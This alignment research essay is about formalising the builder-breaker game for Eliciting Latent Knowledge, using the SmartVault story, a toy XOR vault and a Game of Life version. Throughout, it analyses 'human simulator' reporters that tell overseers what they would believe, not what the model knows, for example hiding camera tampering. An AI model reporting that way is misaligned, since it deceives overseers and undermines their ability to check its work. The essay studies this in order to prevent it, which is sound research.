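# Making builder-breaker tasks machine-checkable with toy models and formal specifications

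## The builder-breaker game and the problem of honest reporting

The builder-breaker game is a pen-and-paper method for AI safety research. One player, the builder, proposes a way to train an AI system so that it behaves well. The other, the breaker, looks for a situation in which that training would produce a system that behaves badly. If the breaker finds one, the builder must propose something else. The players can be two people or one person arguing both sides. They normally make their moves in English, and experts judge who has won. Making the game machine-checkable means rewriting its moves as programs, small trained models or formal theorems, so that a computer can do at least part of the judging.

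The best-known rules come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation. They played the game on a single problem, which was how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot see. The problem is now named after the report, or ELK for short.

### The vault

The report's running example is a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building's many sensors and actuators combine in ways too complicated for the owner to work by hand, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure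 searches many action sequences for one whose forecast rates well.

People rate plans by what the video shows, not by what happens in the room. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or leaves the camera showing a picture of a diamond, gets as high a rating as a plan that stops the thief, and a powerful search may find such a plan. More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool any set of sensors, and because they don't want to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

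The missing information is still somewhere in the predictor. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a robber will tamper with it. The predictor's internal computation must somehow account for the tampering, or the forecast would have been wrong. The predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense, which is intuitive and has no exact definition.

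ARC proposes asking the predictor what is happening. Engineers attach a *reporter* to it, a second output that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A trustworthy "no" would be reason enough to reject the plan, even if the owner had no idea how the tampering worked.

But somebody has to train the reporter, and nobody can supply correct answers for the cases that matter most. The obvious first attempt is to train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, people can follow its plans from start to finish, and its occasional attempts at tampering are blatant. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter trains on their answers in the hope that it stays honest when the cases get harder. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes this hope as plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already built a picture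 of the situation and describing that picture may be the most natural way to answer.

### Two reporters with the same score

To find out how the attempt could fail, the authors suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. The net gives a probability for each value of a variable, given the values of the variables it depends on. Given the first part of the video and the actions, the net yields probabilities for all the other variables. The authors suppose that people also reason with a Bayes net, but one with different variables. A person might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

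The desired reporter is the *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. For the diamond's location, this simply means searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the human options covers that spot. The undesired reporter is the *human simulator*. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, which are all a person would have seen, and works out what that person would conclude. This conclusion can differ from what the person ought to believe, which is the answer the direct translator gives.

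Some notation shows why training can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *o(z)* the observations that can be read off it, and *q* a question. The direct translator computes *D(z, q)*, which is the true answer in cases the predictor understands. The human simulator computes *H(o(z), q)*, where *H* is how a human answers questions from observations. People wrote the training labels after looking at the observations, so every label equals *H(o(z), q)*. If they made no mistakes and the predictor understands every training case, both functions give the true answer on the whole training set. The loss, which training minimizes, depends here only on how answers compare with labels, so it is the same for both.

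The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when the observations are misleading. For example, two worlds could produce the same video, but in one the diamond is safe and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator has the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same answer, "yes, still on the pedestal". The direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

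Mistakes in the labels would further favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't. ARC mostly assumes there are no such mistakes. It thinks careful labelling might remove them all from the training set, and that learning the direct translator looks hard even then. The assumption helps the builder, so a breaker who wins despite it has a stronger result.

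None of this proves that training would produce the human simulator. The authors say only that it isn't obvious which of the two would result from gradient descent, the standard step-by-step procedure for lowering the loss. Under the rules of their game, that uncertainty is enough to defeat the strategy.

### How a round goes

Each round has five steps. The SmartVault example fills them in like this:

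1. The builder proposes a training strategy (train on questions that people can answer confidently).
2. The breaker proposes a test case (the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets).
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case (the direct translator).
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead (the human simulator).
5. The builder can try to show that the scenario is implausible, by asking for more details until they contradict each other, or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

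If the builder wins the argument, the breaker goes back to step 2 and looks for a new case. If the breaker wins, the builder goes back to step 1, though the builder often gets a chance to revise step 3 first, using whatever was clever about the bad reporter.

In the report's next round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and write the labels. The operator knows which trick they used, so a reporter that imitates an onlooker will get some answers wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that uses only human concepts to draw the best conclusions it can from the video. This reporter checks for every trick a person could have thought of and matches the labels as well as the direct translator does, but it still misses an attack that exploits physics no human understands. The report also calls improved versions like this one "human simulators", so the term is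 not limited to reporters that imitate one person watching a screen.

The breaker's test case has to be free of contradiction and physically possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues don't believe that a real network would run on one tidy Bayes net, but they think the strategy should still work if one did. They insist on the worst case because they fear that methods that work on present systems could fail quickly and with little warning as AI becomes more capable. Christiano's earlier essay *My research methodology* (2021) also supports this approach on practical grounds, since thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often much quicker than establishing how it behaves in practice, and an algorithm that has to work everywhere has to work in toy cases, where people can reason easily. The worst-case rule also makes the game a candidate for machine checking,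 because it lets a toy predictor count just as much as a realistic superhuman one, which no one can give a computer.

The same essay gives an example of step 5. Christiano imagined an AI that models the world by simulating it at the level of atoms, then noticed that this is impossible when the computer running the simulation is part of that world. The story was inconsistent, so it didn't defeat the builder's proposal. But a predictor that uses concepts merely lower-level than ours, or just alien to us, raises the same difficulty without the contradiction.

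A commenter on Abram Demski's essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) objected that the game pushes researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space", having rejected simple methods that experiments might have vindicated. Demski answered that the builder is free to raise those considerations. That reply is fair for Demski's version of the game, where a builder may defend a claim about probabilities, but it helps much less under ARC's worst-case rule, where "this probably won't happen" is no defence.

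To win, the breaker must argue that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better, which ARC splits into three conditions. First, the model has to understand the question. It's enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. Second, the answer has to be plainly wrong, which usually requires a concrete question and a central example. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs is a central example of robbery, but one who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years is not, so a breaker can't win with that case. Third, the model has to know that its answer is wrong. The clearest evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. Without these conditions, the breaker could win with a trick question or a model too weak to know the answer.

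### The promise of precision

Players rarely spell out a move in full. A builder might start with an idea like "only label the cases we're confident about", which could cover many different strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once. The builder has to supply more detail only if that proves difficult. According to Christiano and colleagues, this stays honest because "it should always be possible to get more precise if needed". They compare themselves to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, expecting that someone could formalise it. If a vague counterexample resisted every attempt to make it precise, they would take that as a sign that they had overstepped their intuitions and should be more careful.

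So an attempt to formalise a move also tests the informal game. It is less clear how far to expect the promise to hold, and Christiano is more guarded about it in *My research methodology*. Someone who studies algorithms for graphs (networks of points and connecting edges) may also begin with a vague hard case, such as two dense clusters with only two edges between them. But they can always list every point and edge, while too much happens in a story about the world for anyone to list it all. Christiano thinks this is mostly a difference of degree. Theorists seldom write out the whole graph either, and they can often specify the parts of a failure story that matter, such as the formal language in which a learned system makes deductions and the order in which it searches for proofs. Cryptography went through a similar stage, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something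 about a secret, before they had exact definitions of security. This makes the promise more believable for the inside of the model than for the diamond, the room and the people watching.

Demski describes a game that becomes more precise as it goes on, with plans and objections that are loose early and formal later. Demski sees a minor technical objection to a rough plan as good news for the builder. A breaker who thought the whole plan hopeless would have produced a counterexample to its central idea, so the minor objection suggests that the plan has held up as a rough plan and now needs a more exact statement. Demski allows that the breaker may instead have a vague sense that the plan will fail but find only small flaws, and still counts this as progress. Demski also treats the game as cooperative, and wants each counterexample to rule out as many similar proposals as possible. Formalising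 too early can work against this aim, because a computer can confirm that one exact version of a plan fails when the builder may need to change only a detail to avoid the counterexample.

### Who decides

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public and offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant won by proposing a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that a breaker would need to specify something new about the test case to defeat the strategy. Awards were at ARC's discretion, and ARC warned that the "rules of the game" were not fully precise.

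The ELK prize contest received 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The judges acknowledged that they had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", that their standards had shifted slightly between the first and second halves of the contest, and that they had no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which they had no time to correct.

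One of those calls concerned proposals that penalised a reporter for drawing on too much of the predictor's internal state. The counterexample that beat them had the same structure as one already in ARC's report but was technically different. The prize depended on whether it counted as new, which ARC called "a little bit ambiguous". Most of these proposals also contained other ingredients that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat, so the judges could mostly avoid deciding.

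Entrants also had trouble. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board and entered although he was ineligible for a prize, called ELK a "pretty vaguely defined problem" in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) and expected most players to spend over half their time working out the rules. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one prizewinner tried to rebut ARC's argument against a proposal. Another reader asked to see a strategy that escaped all the counterexamples, even with an unacceptable loss of performance, to learn what escaping them looked like.

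A program that checked entries would have applied the same standard to all of them, and entrants could have run it before submitting. It would not have settled whether the standard was right, but expert judgement is inconsistent enough to make the trade attractive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of research judgement, had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by an AI. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues who had scored the pair separately agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Ranking proposals by quality is a less well defined task than deciding whether a counterexample works, so judges of the builder-breaker game may well do better.

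The need for a mechanical judge grows when AI systems play the game. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimising AI systems' work for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems can also produce too much work for people to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the AI systems that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used as researchers produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Those systems worked on problems where benchmarks could measure success, and the paper expressly says that eliciting latent knowledge is not such a problem.

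## What has to be written down before a counterexample can be run

Someone who hears the SmartVault story fills in most of it without noticing. They take for granted what the room contains, what the camera can show, and that there is a plain fact about whether the diamond is there. A computer has none of this until somebody types it in. To run a counterexample to an ELK strategy, a program needs at least eight things:

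1. a set of world states
2. an observation map, which gives what the human sees in each state
3. a predictor state, which is the internal computation that the reporter reads
4. a model of the human judge, which turns observations into labels
5. a question, with a rule that gives its true answer in every state
6. a training distribution, which fixes the states the reporter trains on and how often each comes up
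7. a training strategy
8. a good reporter and a bad one

### What the English leaves open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define most of the items on this list in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. They define a training problem as a diagram, the variables that the developers can observe, and the distributions over the world that the developers can train on. A training strategy consists of a reward function, a procedure for sampling data, and an algorithm that takes an agent and the data and returns a trained agent. A question is a request for the value of one variable in the diagram, so it always has a true answer.

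The running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no instrument for it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. A checker can enforce this restriction by rejecting any strategy whose loss function reads a variable that isn't on the developers' list of measured variables. A strategy written in English can easily break the restriction by accident, for instance by proposing to reward the reporter "for being right".

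*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which analyses training on feedback from people who see only part of what happens, writes the observation map as the probability of each observation given the state. A camera that always shows the same picture in the same state is the special case where every probability is 0 or 1. But people can't always use the data they receive. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its raw laser measurements to its owner, who can't interpret them, while the drone infers the shapes of nearby objects from the same measurements. A program has to specify whether the owner counts as seeing those shapes.

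The breaker has to specify how the predictor works internally as well as what it forecasts. Two predictors can forecast the same video from very different internal states, and a reporter might find the answer easily in one and with great difficulty in the other. The breaker also has to specify a separate training distribution for the predictor. The predictor has to forecast the results of sophisticated plans, which the reporter's training set leaves out because people can't label them.

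Christiano and colleagues wrote part of their problem as pseudocode, in which the judge is a class called `Human` with two functions, one that poses a question about a video and one that assigns a loss to an answer. Both functions are unimplemented and contain only comments, such as a note that the question should be one the human thinks has an unambiguous answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests what could replace the comments. Its human belief models include an ontology (the concepts the person thinks in), a belief about which features are present, and a function that scores observations. Friedl and colleagues use a simpler judge that sees some of the variables, works out the most probable answer, and rewards the agent for giving the same one. They assume that this judge has a correct model of the world, which they admit is too optimistic.

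The strategy needs a budget, stated in numbers so that a program can check it. ARC wants a solution that takes about as much computation to train as the original model, runs about as fast and forecasts about as well. Some of its counterexamples depend on these limits. If AI assistants could teach people everything the predictor knows, human labels would be much better, but the breaker replies that the teaching may require far more resources than training the predictor did.

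Reporters are the hardest part to specify. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an essay on the problem's set-up, argues that the human simulator is only one example of a reporter that works out answers for itself instead of looking them up in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues mention a more contrived reporter, which answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They leave such cases out because they expect realistic regularization to deal with them. A program can't rely on that expectation, so it needs an explicit class of admissible reporters. Otherwise the breaker will win every round by proposing a contrived one.

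### Existence, preference and learning

With all eight parts in place, "the strategy fails" can still mean three different things.

An *existence* claim is a claim that some bad reporter fits the training data at least as well as every good one. The breaker has to produce a bad reporter *b* such that *L(b) ≤ L(g)* for every good reporter *g*, where *L(r)* is the training loss of reporter *r*. In a small world, a program can check this by running the reporters on every training state.

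A *preference* claim is about the full objective, including any regularizer. If *R* is the penalty and *λ* its weight, the breaker has to show that *L(b) + λR(b) ≤ L(g) + λR(g)*, again for every good reporter *g*. Many programs give the same answers, and some are much shorter or faster, so comparing the human simulator with a clumsy version of the direct translator doesn't prove the claim. The checker needs either a set of good reporters small enough to search or a proof of a lower bound on their scores.

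A *learning* claim is that the actual optimiser, started from random weights, ends up at a bad reporter. Testing it requires specifying an architecture, a step size, a stopping rule, a threshold for calling a trained network bad, and several random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), because a single run could be a fluke in either direction. Even if a strategy produces a good reporter in 20 runs out of 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

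One good test score also doesn't settle whether a particular run went well. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined whether networks from "lucky" seeds kept their advantage in certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the output, on a second test set. Scores on the two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6% for networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost. This is only weak evidence about reporters, because robustness is a different property from honesty, but it is a reason to train several reporters and test each one on fresh cases.

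The breaker has to show more for preference than for existence, and more still for learning, but a later claim can hold without an earlier one. A heavy penalty can favour a small bad reporter that fits the data slightly worse than the good one, and an optimiser can get stuck at a bad reporter that doesn't have the best score. If the strategy has no penalty, existence implies preference in the weak sense that the two reporters tie.

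These differences are easy to miss in English. Christiano and colleagues introduce their first counterexample as a bad behaviour that the strategy "will learn", while the rules of their game require only a reporter that "could be learned". They argue only that such a reporter exists, since they show only that the human simulator and the direct translator perform equally well on the training data. *ELK Proposal*, another attempt at the problem, starts from the same claim.

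Most of the counterexamples to better training data are also existence claims. When a human operator writes the labels, the breaker's improved simulator again ties with the direct translator. When AI assistants help the operator, the breaker makes the same claim relative to a computing budget. A third strategy, in which people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the video, faces a different kind of counterexample. The breaker objects that the best model may contain nothing corresponding to "diamond", which would leave people unable to write labels about diamonds. None of the three claims covers this failure, which a program would encounter earlier, when the judge returns no answer.

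The counterexamples to regularizers are preference claims. For each penalty, the breaker describes a test case in which a bad reporter's penalty is no higher than the direct translator's. Christiano and colleagues then assume that training will find whichever reporter has the lower penalty, which lets them move from a claim about preference to a claim about learning. Their confidence varies from one penalty to another. They can't rule out a clever dataset that would make the direct translator faster than its rivals, and they call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". Their point that mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator is also a preference claim.

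The two main theorems in Friedl and colleagues divide in the same way. One is an existence claim: if the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a strategy that is indifferent between agents with equally good training behaviour "may output" one that simulates the judge. The other is a preference claim: if the judge makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training simulates the judge.

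Neither theorem is about what gradient descent finds, and none of ARC's counterexamples shows learning, since that takes a trained network. Under ARC's rules the breaker doesn't need a trained network, because they can win the round with an existence claim unless the builder can rebut it. A machine-checked task has to state which claim the breaker must establish, because a strategy can fail by the first standard and survive by the third.

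### A toy vault

The following vault is an invented example, small enough to check by hand. Its state consists of *k* hidden bits and a bit *T*, which is 1 if someone has tampered with the camera. The diamond bit *D* is the XOR of the hidden bits, so it is 1 (the diamond is there) if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden bits are random, knowing all but one of them gives no information about *D*. This loosely imitates a predictor in which the human idea of a diamond is spread over many variables.

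The camera shows *C = D OR T*, so it shows a diamond if there is one (*D = 1*) or if someone has tampered (*T = 1*). The predictor forecasts *C*, and its state contains all the hidden bits and *T*. The human sees only *C* and, when asked whether the diamond is there, answers "yes" if *C* is 1 and "no" if it is 0. The reporter trains on the states with *T = 0*, each equally often, and the strategy is to minimise the number of answers that differ from the human's. The direct translator answers *D*, and the human simulator answers *C*.

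For *k = 3* there are 16 states. In the 8 training states the camera is accurate, so *C* equals *D* and both reporters are right. In the 8 tampered states the camera always shows a diamond, so the simulator always answers "yes", which is wrong in the 4 states where the diamond is missing. The translator is right in all 16. A program can confirm the existence claim by checking every state. The simulator is wrong in half of the tampered states for any *k*, so a larger *k* changes nothing essential.

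It is reasonable for the human in this vault to trust the camera, because a perfectly rational judge who sees only the camera would give the same answers. Suppose the judge knows exactly how the vault works and considers all 16 states equally likely. The camera shows a diamond in 12 states, and the diamond is really there in 8 of those, so "yes" is the best guess and is right with probability 2/3. When the camera shows no diamond, "no" is certain to be right.

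The vault also shows that merely claiming a bad reporter exists has little value. There are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the 16 states. Of these, 2^8 = 256 match all the training labels, and only one is right everywhere. The other 255 are bad reporters, and most are absurd. The claim is more interesting if the bad reporter can use only what the camera shows, which is a single bit. There are only four functions of a single bit, and the human simulator is the only one that fits the training labels.

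The simulator and the translator have the same plain loss. Adding one tampered state without a diamond to the training set, labeled by the human, breaks the tie. The human labels it "yes" and the simulator gives the same answer, but the translator answers "no", so it disagrees with one of the nine labels. The simulator now has strictly lower loss. A penalty on size or computing time could also break the tie, but which of the two it would favor depends on how easily the reporter can find *D* in the predictor's state.

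### Whether the predictor knows

The breaker has to show that the model gave a bad answer *despite knowing better*, and this toy vault doesn't allow that. The simulator's four errors all occur when *T = 1*, where the camera shows a diamond whatever *D* is. A predictor that checks *T* first could forecast a diamond on the screen in those states without working out the XOR. Its forecasts would be perfect in all 16 states, and the builder could fairly reply that the reporter passed on everything the predictor knew about the diamond.

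The same difficulty arises in informal discussions of ELK. *Is ELK enough?* describes cases in which a plan contains enough information to locate the diamond, but with some reasonable kinds of predictor, even the direct translator would answer "yes" wherever the diamond was. The direct translator cannot report the diamond's location if the predictor never computes it.

The breaker can choose the predictor, and could choose one that always computes *D* before looking at *T*. The predictor's state would then contain the value of *D*, but the predictor wouldn't use it in the tampered states. Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that a model knows something, and an unused value lacks some of them. They look for a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact and helps the model reach a lower loss. This should also hold on the particular input where the answer is wrong, meaning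 that the model's forecast would have done significantly worse if the fact had been otherwise. They don't regard these signs as necessary for knowledge, and they say they can't test for them in an arbitrary situation.

A simple partial test in a toy world is to flip one hidden bit, which flips *D*, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the correct forecast changes. In the tampered states of this vault it never does, so none of the four errors passes.

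A checker with a looser definition would have missed the flaw. Friedl and colleagues call a variable knowable if the agent's inputs leave it only one possible value. *D* is knowable in all 16 states because the hidden bits determine it. This is a reasonable definition of being in a position to know, but it doesn't require the model to use the information.

The repair is to add a second sensor, so that the predictor's loss depends on the diamond even after tampering. This sensor shows *S = D AND g*, where *g* is another hidden bit, separate from the three that determine *D*. The predictor's state includes *g*, and its loss now covers its forecasts of both *C* and *S*. The human can't read the second sensor, just as the drone's owner can't read the laser data, so the human's answers and the two reporters don't change.

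There are now 32 states, and both reporters are right in all 16 training states. The other 16 divide as follows:

| *D* | *g* | Tampered states | *S* | Simulator's answer | Does flipping *D* change the correct forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | "yes" (wrong) | no |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | "yes" (wrong) | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | "yes" (right) | no |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | "yes" (right) | yes |

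The simulator is wrong in 8 of the 16 tampered states, but the repair works for only half of these errors, the four where *g = 1*. In those states the correct forecast for *S* is *D*, so to get it right the predictor must in effect compute whether the diamond is there. When *g = 0*, the second sensor shows 0 whatever *D* is, so the predictor can still ignore the diamond. The breaker needs only one good case, so four are enough, but a checker that counted all eight would overstate the result.

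Replacing AND with XOR, so that *S = D XOR g*, makes all eight errors pass the test, because flipping *D* then always flips *S*. It is still debatable whether the predictor represents *D*, even though its forecast depends on *D* in every state. The predictor can combine its four bits in any order, and if it starts with *g* and the first hidden bit, it can compute *S* without ever computing *D*. The flip test checks only which forecasts are correct, so it can't determine how the predictor computes them.

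The result also depends on the assumption that the human can't read the second sensor. Suppose they could, and again considered all the states equally likely. When the camera showed a diamond and the second sensor showed 0, the diamond would be there in 8 of the 16 possible states, so the simulator's number of errors would depend on how the programmer told the judge to break ties.

Even with the second sensor, the vault supports only an existence claim and, because the strategy has no penalty, a tie. Nobody has trained a network on it, so it provides no evidence about learning. It also skips ARC's requirement that the model understand the question, because the vault contains no language and the programmer declares that "Is the diamond there?" means *D*. Friedl and colleagues similarly simplify by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They acknowledge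 that without this assumption, it may be hard even to define an honest answer about something that has no counterpart in the agent's picture of the world.

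## The Game of Life version of the problem

Christiano and colleagues knew that the diamond story is imprecise, so they added an appendix that restates the problem in Conway's Game of Life to show that their arguments still hold in a more exact setting. The Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours (out of eight) survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. There is no randomness, so the starting grid determines every later one. Recognisable objects emerge from these rules. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes. A *glider*, which has five live cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

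### Cells and objects

The appendix assumes that the predictor has learned the true rules. The predictor's internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. It starts from a prior, discards every history that contradicts the observations so far, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. To make a forecast, it picks one of the remaining histories and reads off the later observations.

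People in this world can't see cells. They see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain changes in these counts with a short list of objects:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | still |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth |
| C | 6 to 8 | flickers |
| D | 5 | moves diagonally |
| E | 13 | moves along a row or column, twice as fast as D |

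People call anything else "Active" if it keeps changing and "Stable" if it doesn't. In their theory, on each step an Active region has a 10% chance of turning Stable, a 5% chance of decaying into an A and a 2% chance of emitting a D. They reason as the predictor does, but over histories of objects.

D is the glider, though people don't know that it consists of cells. To find the probability that a D is at some place and time, the direct translator looks up the glider's cell pattern and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have the pattern there. For each cell history, the human simulator works out the counts a person would have seen and reports the probability that person would give to a D being there.

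*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier version, describes a case where the two reporters disagree, which the appendix never does. The post came out of a week's work with Christiano and now carries a note that the ELK report has superseded it. In its example, people guard a glider with thick walls of still cells. An adversary turns part of a wall into "soup", a churning mass of cells that regulates its own cell count so that it looks still. The human simulator would report that the wall is intact. The post supposes that such soup could exist but doesn't construct any.

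Nobody can hack the camera in either version, because the camera isn't part of the grid. An adversary can only arrange cells to make the counts misleading. The earlier post says it leaves out people and cameras made of cells, and argues that including them would make the problem harder. If so, the omission doesn't weaken a breaker's counterexample, which would succeed even on the easier problem.

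### Why the translator might cost more

If a strategy penalises complicated or slow reporters, the breaker wants the human simulator to be the cheaper one. The appendix first compares the length of the two programs, with four assumptions:

- Counting cells, and checking whether a history contains a pattern or an object, take little code. That leaves the translator's table of cell patterns to compare with the human's method of inference.
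- The only long part of the human's method is the theory of how objects behave.
- As objects get larger, this theory grows more slowly than the number of cells in them. A spaceship of a million cells may still just move in a straight line.
- The table has to list every cell, so it grows in proportion to the objects.

So for large enough objects, the table could be longer than the theory. The argument about computing time is similar. Looking up a pattern, querying an object history and extracting the counts are all assumed to be quick. Matching a pattern takes time proportional to its number of cells. The time human inference takes is supposed to grow more slowly, because people are assumed to observe larger objects more coarsely.

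The largest object in the appendix has 13 cells, so neither argument applies to the example as it stands, and the breaker still has to supply a family of ever larger objects. It is also doubtful that the table must list every cell, since a short program can generate a large pattern if it is regular, or search for it. "The smallest pattern that reappears one cell along the diagonal after four steps" identifies the glider without listing any cells. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea elsewhere in their report, where a reporter would identify diamonds by a few known properties instead of by their arrangement of quarks. Searching for a large pattern would be hopelessly slow, so this reply helps the builder if the penalty is on length but not if it is on time.

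The weak point in the argument about time is the assumption that extracting the counts is quick. To count the live cells in one block, a program has to read a million cells, at least as many as it would read to match any pattern that fits inside the block. The breaker can fairly answer that the predictor has already done the counting, but then the task has to specify which program's running time includes the shared computation. As written, the human's inference also runs through every possible object history, and starts again for each cell history, so the simulator in the appendix would be much slower than the translator. The breaker needs a faster method of human inference, which the appendix doesn't give. The appendix claims only that it is "possible" that the translator takes longer, which is suitably modest.

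### From pseudocode to a program

The appendix's code looks like Python, but Python would reject it at once, because five of the functions contain only comments. Filling them in would expose three more errors:

- `human_inference` starts from `predictor_prior()`, and nothing ever calls `human_prior()`.
- `intended_translator`, the direct translator, adds up probabilities in a number called `answer` and then returns `sum(answer.values())`. A number has no values to sum.
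- `human_simulator` loops over `cell_traj` but then uses `cell_trajectory`, a name that it never defines.

A programmer would quickly fix the last two mistakes. The wrong prior is more dangerous. If the function that extracts human observations accepted cell histories, the program would run, but the simulated people would reason with the true rules of the world. The difference between the human's picture and the predictor's would disappear without any error message.

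Two of the five empty functions extract observations, two supply priors, and `convert_pattern` looks up an object's cell pattern. Counting cells is easy, but the human prior requires numbers that the appendix omits, such as how many objects the world starts with. It must also give nonzero probability to every sequence of counts that can occur, or the human's inference will discard every history and divide by zero. The earlier post suggests fitting the human's rules to simulations of random soup, which seems a sensible way to get the numbers.

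`convert_pattern` is harder to write than it looks. A glider cycles through four shapes, so a function that returns only one pattern will find it on one step in four. "Active" has no pattern at all, yet one sample question in the appendix is whether a cell is Active. Another is where a D at (4, 10) will be four steps later, and the given answer is (5, 11). Both positions are in the same block and produce the same count, so the people in the example couldn't see the movement they are asked about.

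Like the block, the *tub* is a still pattern with four live cells, arranged around a dead one. It fits the human description of an A, but a table that lists only the block excludes it. Whoever fills in the table decides what people mean by "A", and working out that kind of correspondence is much of what a reporter has to do in ELK.

If A means only the block, the two patterns give a counterexample that anyone can check by hand, though it is invented for this report and not part of the appendix. When a block loses one live cell, the other three restore it, so the count goes 4, 3, 4 and stays at 4. A tub that loses one live cell collapses, and the count goes 4, 3, 2, 0. A person who knows of no other still object with four cells might see the second sequence and conclude that something had destroyed an A. The human simulator would say the same, while the direct translator would answer that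 there was never an A. The predictor has to distinguish the two patterns, because swapping the tub for a block changes the correct forecast. But the predictor in the appendix gets only the counts, so this example needs an extra input that people can't interpret, such as a list of the cells switched on at the start. A builder could also object that calling a tub an "A" isn't plainly wrong.

Even a completed program could run only on a tiny grid, because a grid of *n* cells has 2^*n* starting states, each with its own history. A 4-by-4 grid has 65,536 histories, a 5-by-5 grid about 34 million and a 6-by-6 grid about 69 billion. For a single 1,000-by-1,000 block, the number has 301,030 digits. A runnable version would need a small grid, smaller blocks to count, a fixed number of steps and a rule for the edges. That rule could treat every cell outside the grid as dead, as Springer and Kenyon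 (2020) do in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*.

The argument about resource use needs huge objects, which don't fit on a tiny grid. Sampling random starting states on a larger grid wouldn't help much, since hardly any would match a long sequence of counts. A breaker could instead allow only starting states made by placing a few listed objects on an empty grid. This would keep the number of histories manageable, and the breaker may choose such a world under the worst-case rule.

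A trained predictor raises a different difficulty, because a network large enough to compute Life may still fail to learn it. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) shows that a two-layer convolutional network with 23 trainable parameters can compute one step of Life, but Springer and Kenyon found that networks learned the step reliably only when they were much wider than the minimum. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that a different activation function, the non-linear part of each layer, makes learning much easier. All these networks see the whole grid, whereas the appendix's predictor has to infer it from counts.

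### Finding gliders from a correlation

In *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), published a year after the ELK report, Christiano illustrates a different approach, in which nobody has to label examples. He imagines scientists who live in the Game of Life but don't know its rules. They have only two sensors, each of which fires when its cell is alive. The sensors are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to get from one to the other.

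Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors fired independently, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this pattern on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, and suspect that something is travelling between the sensors. Christiano made up these rates for the example.

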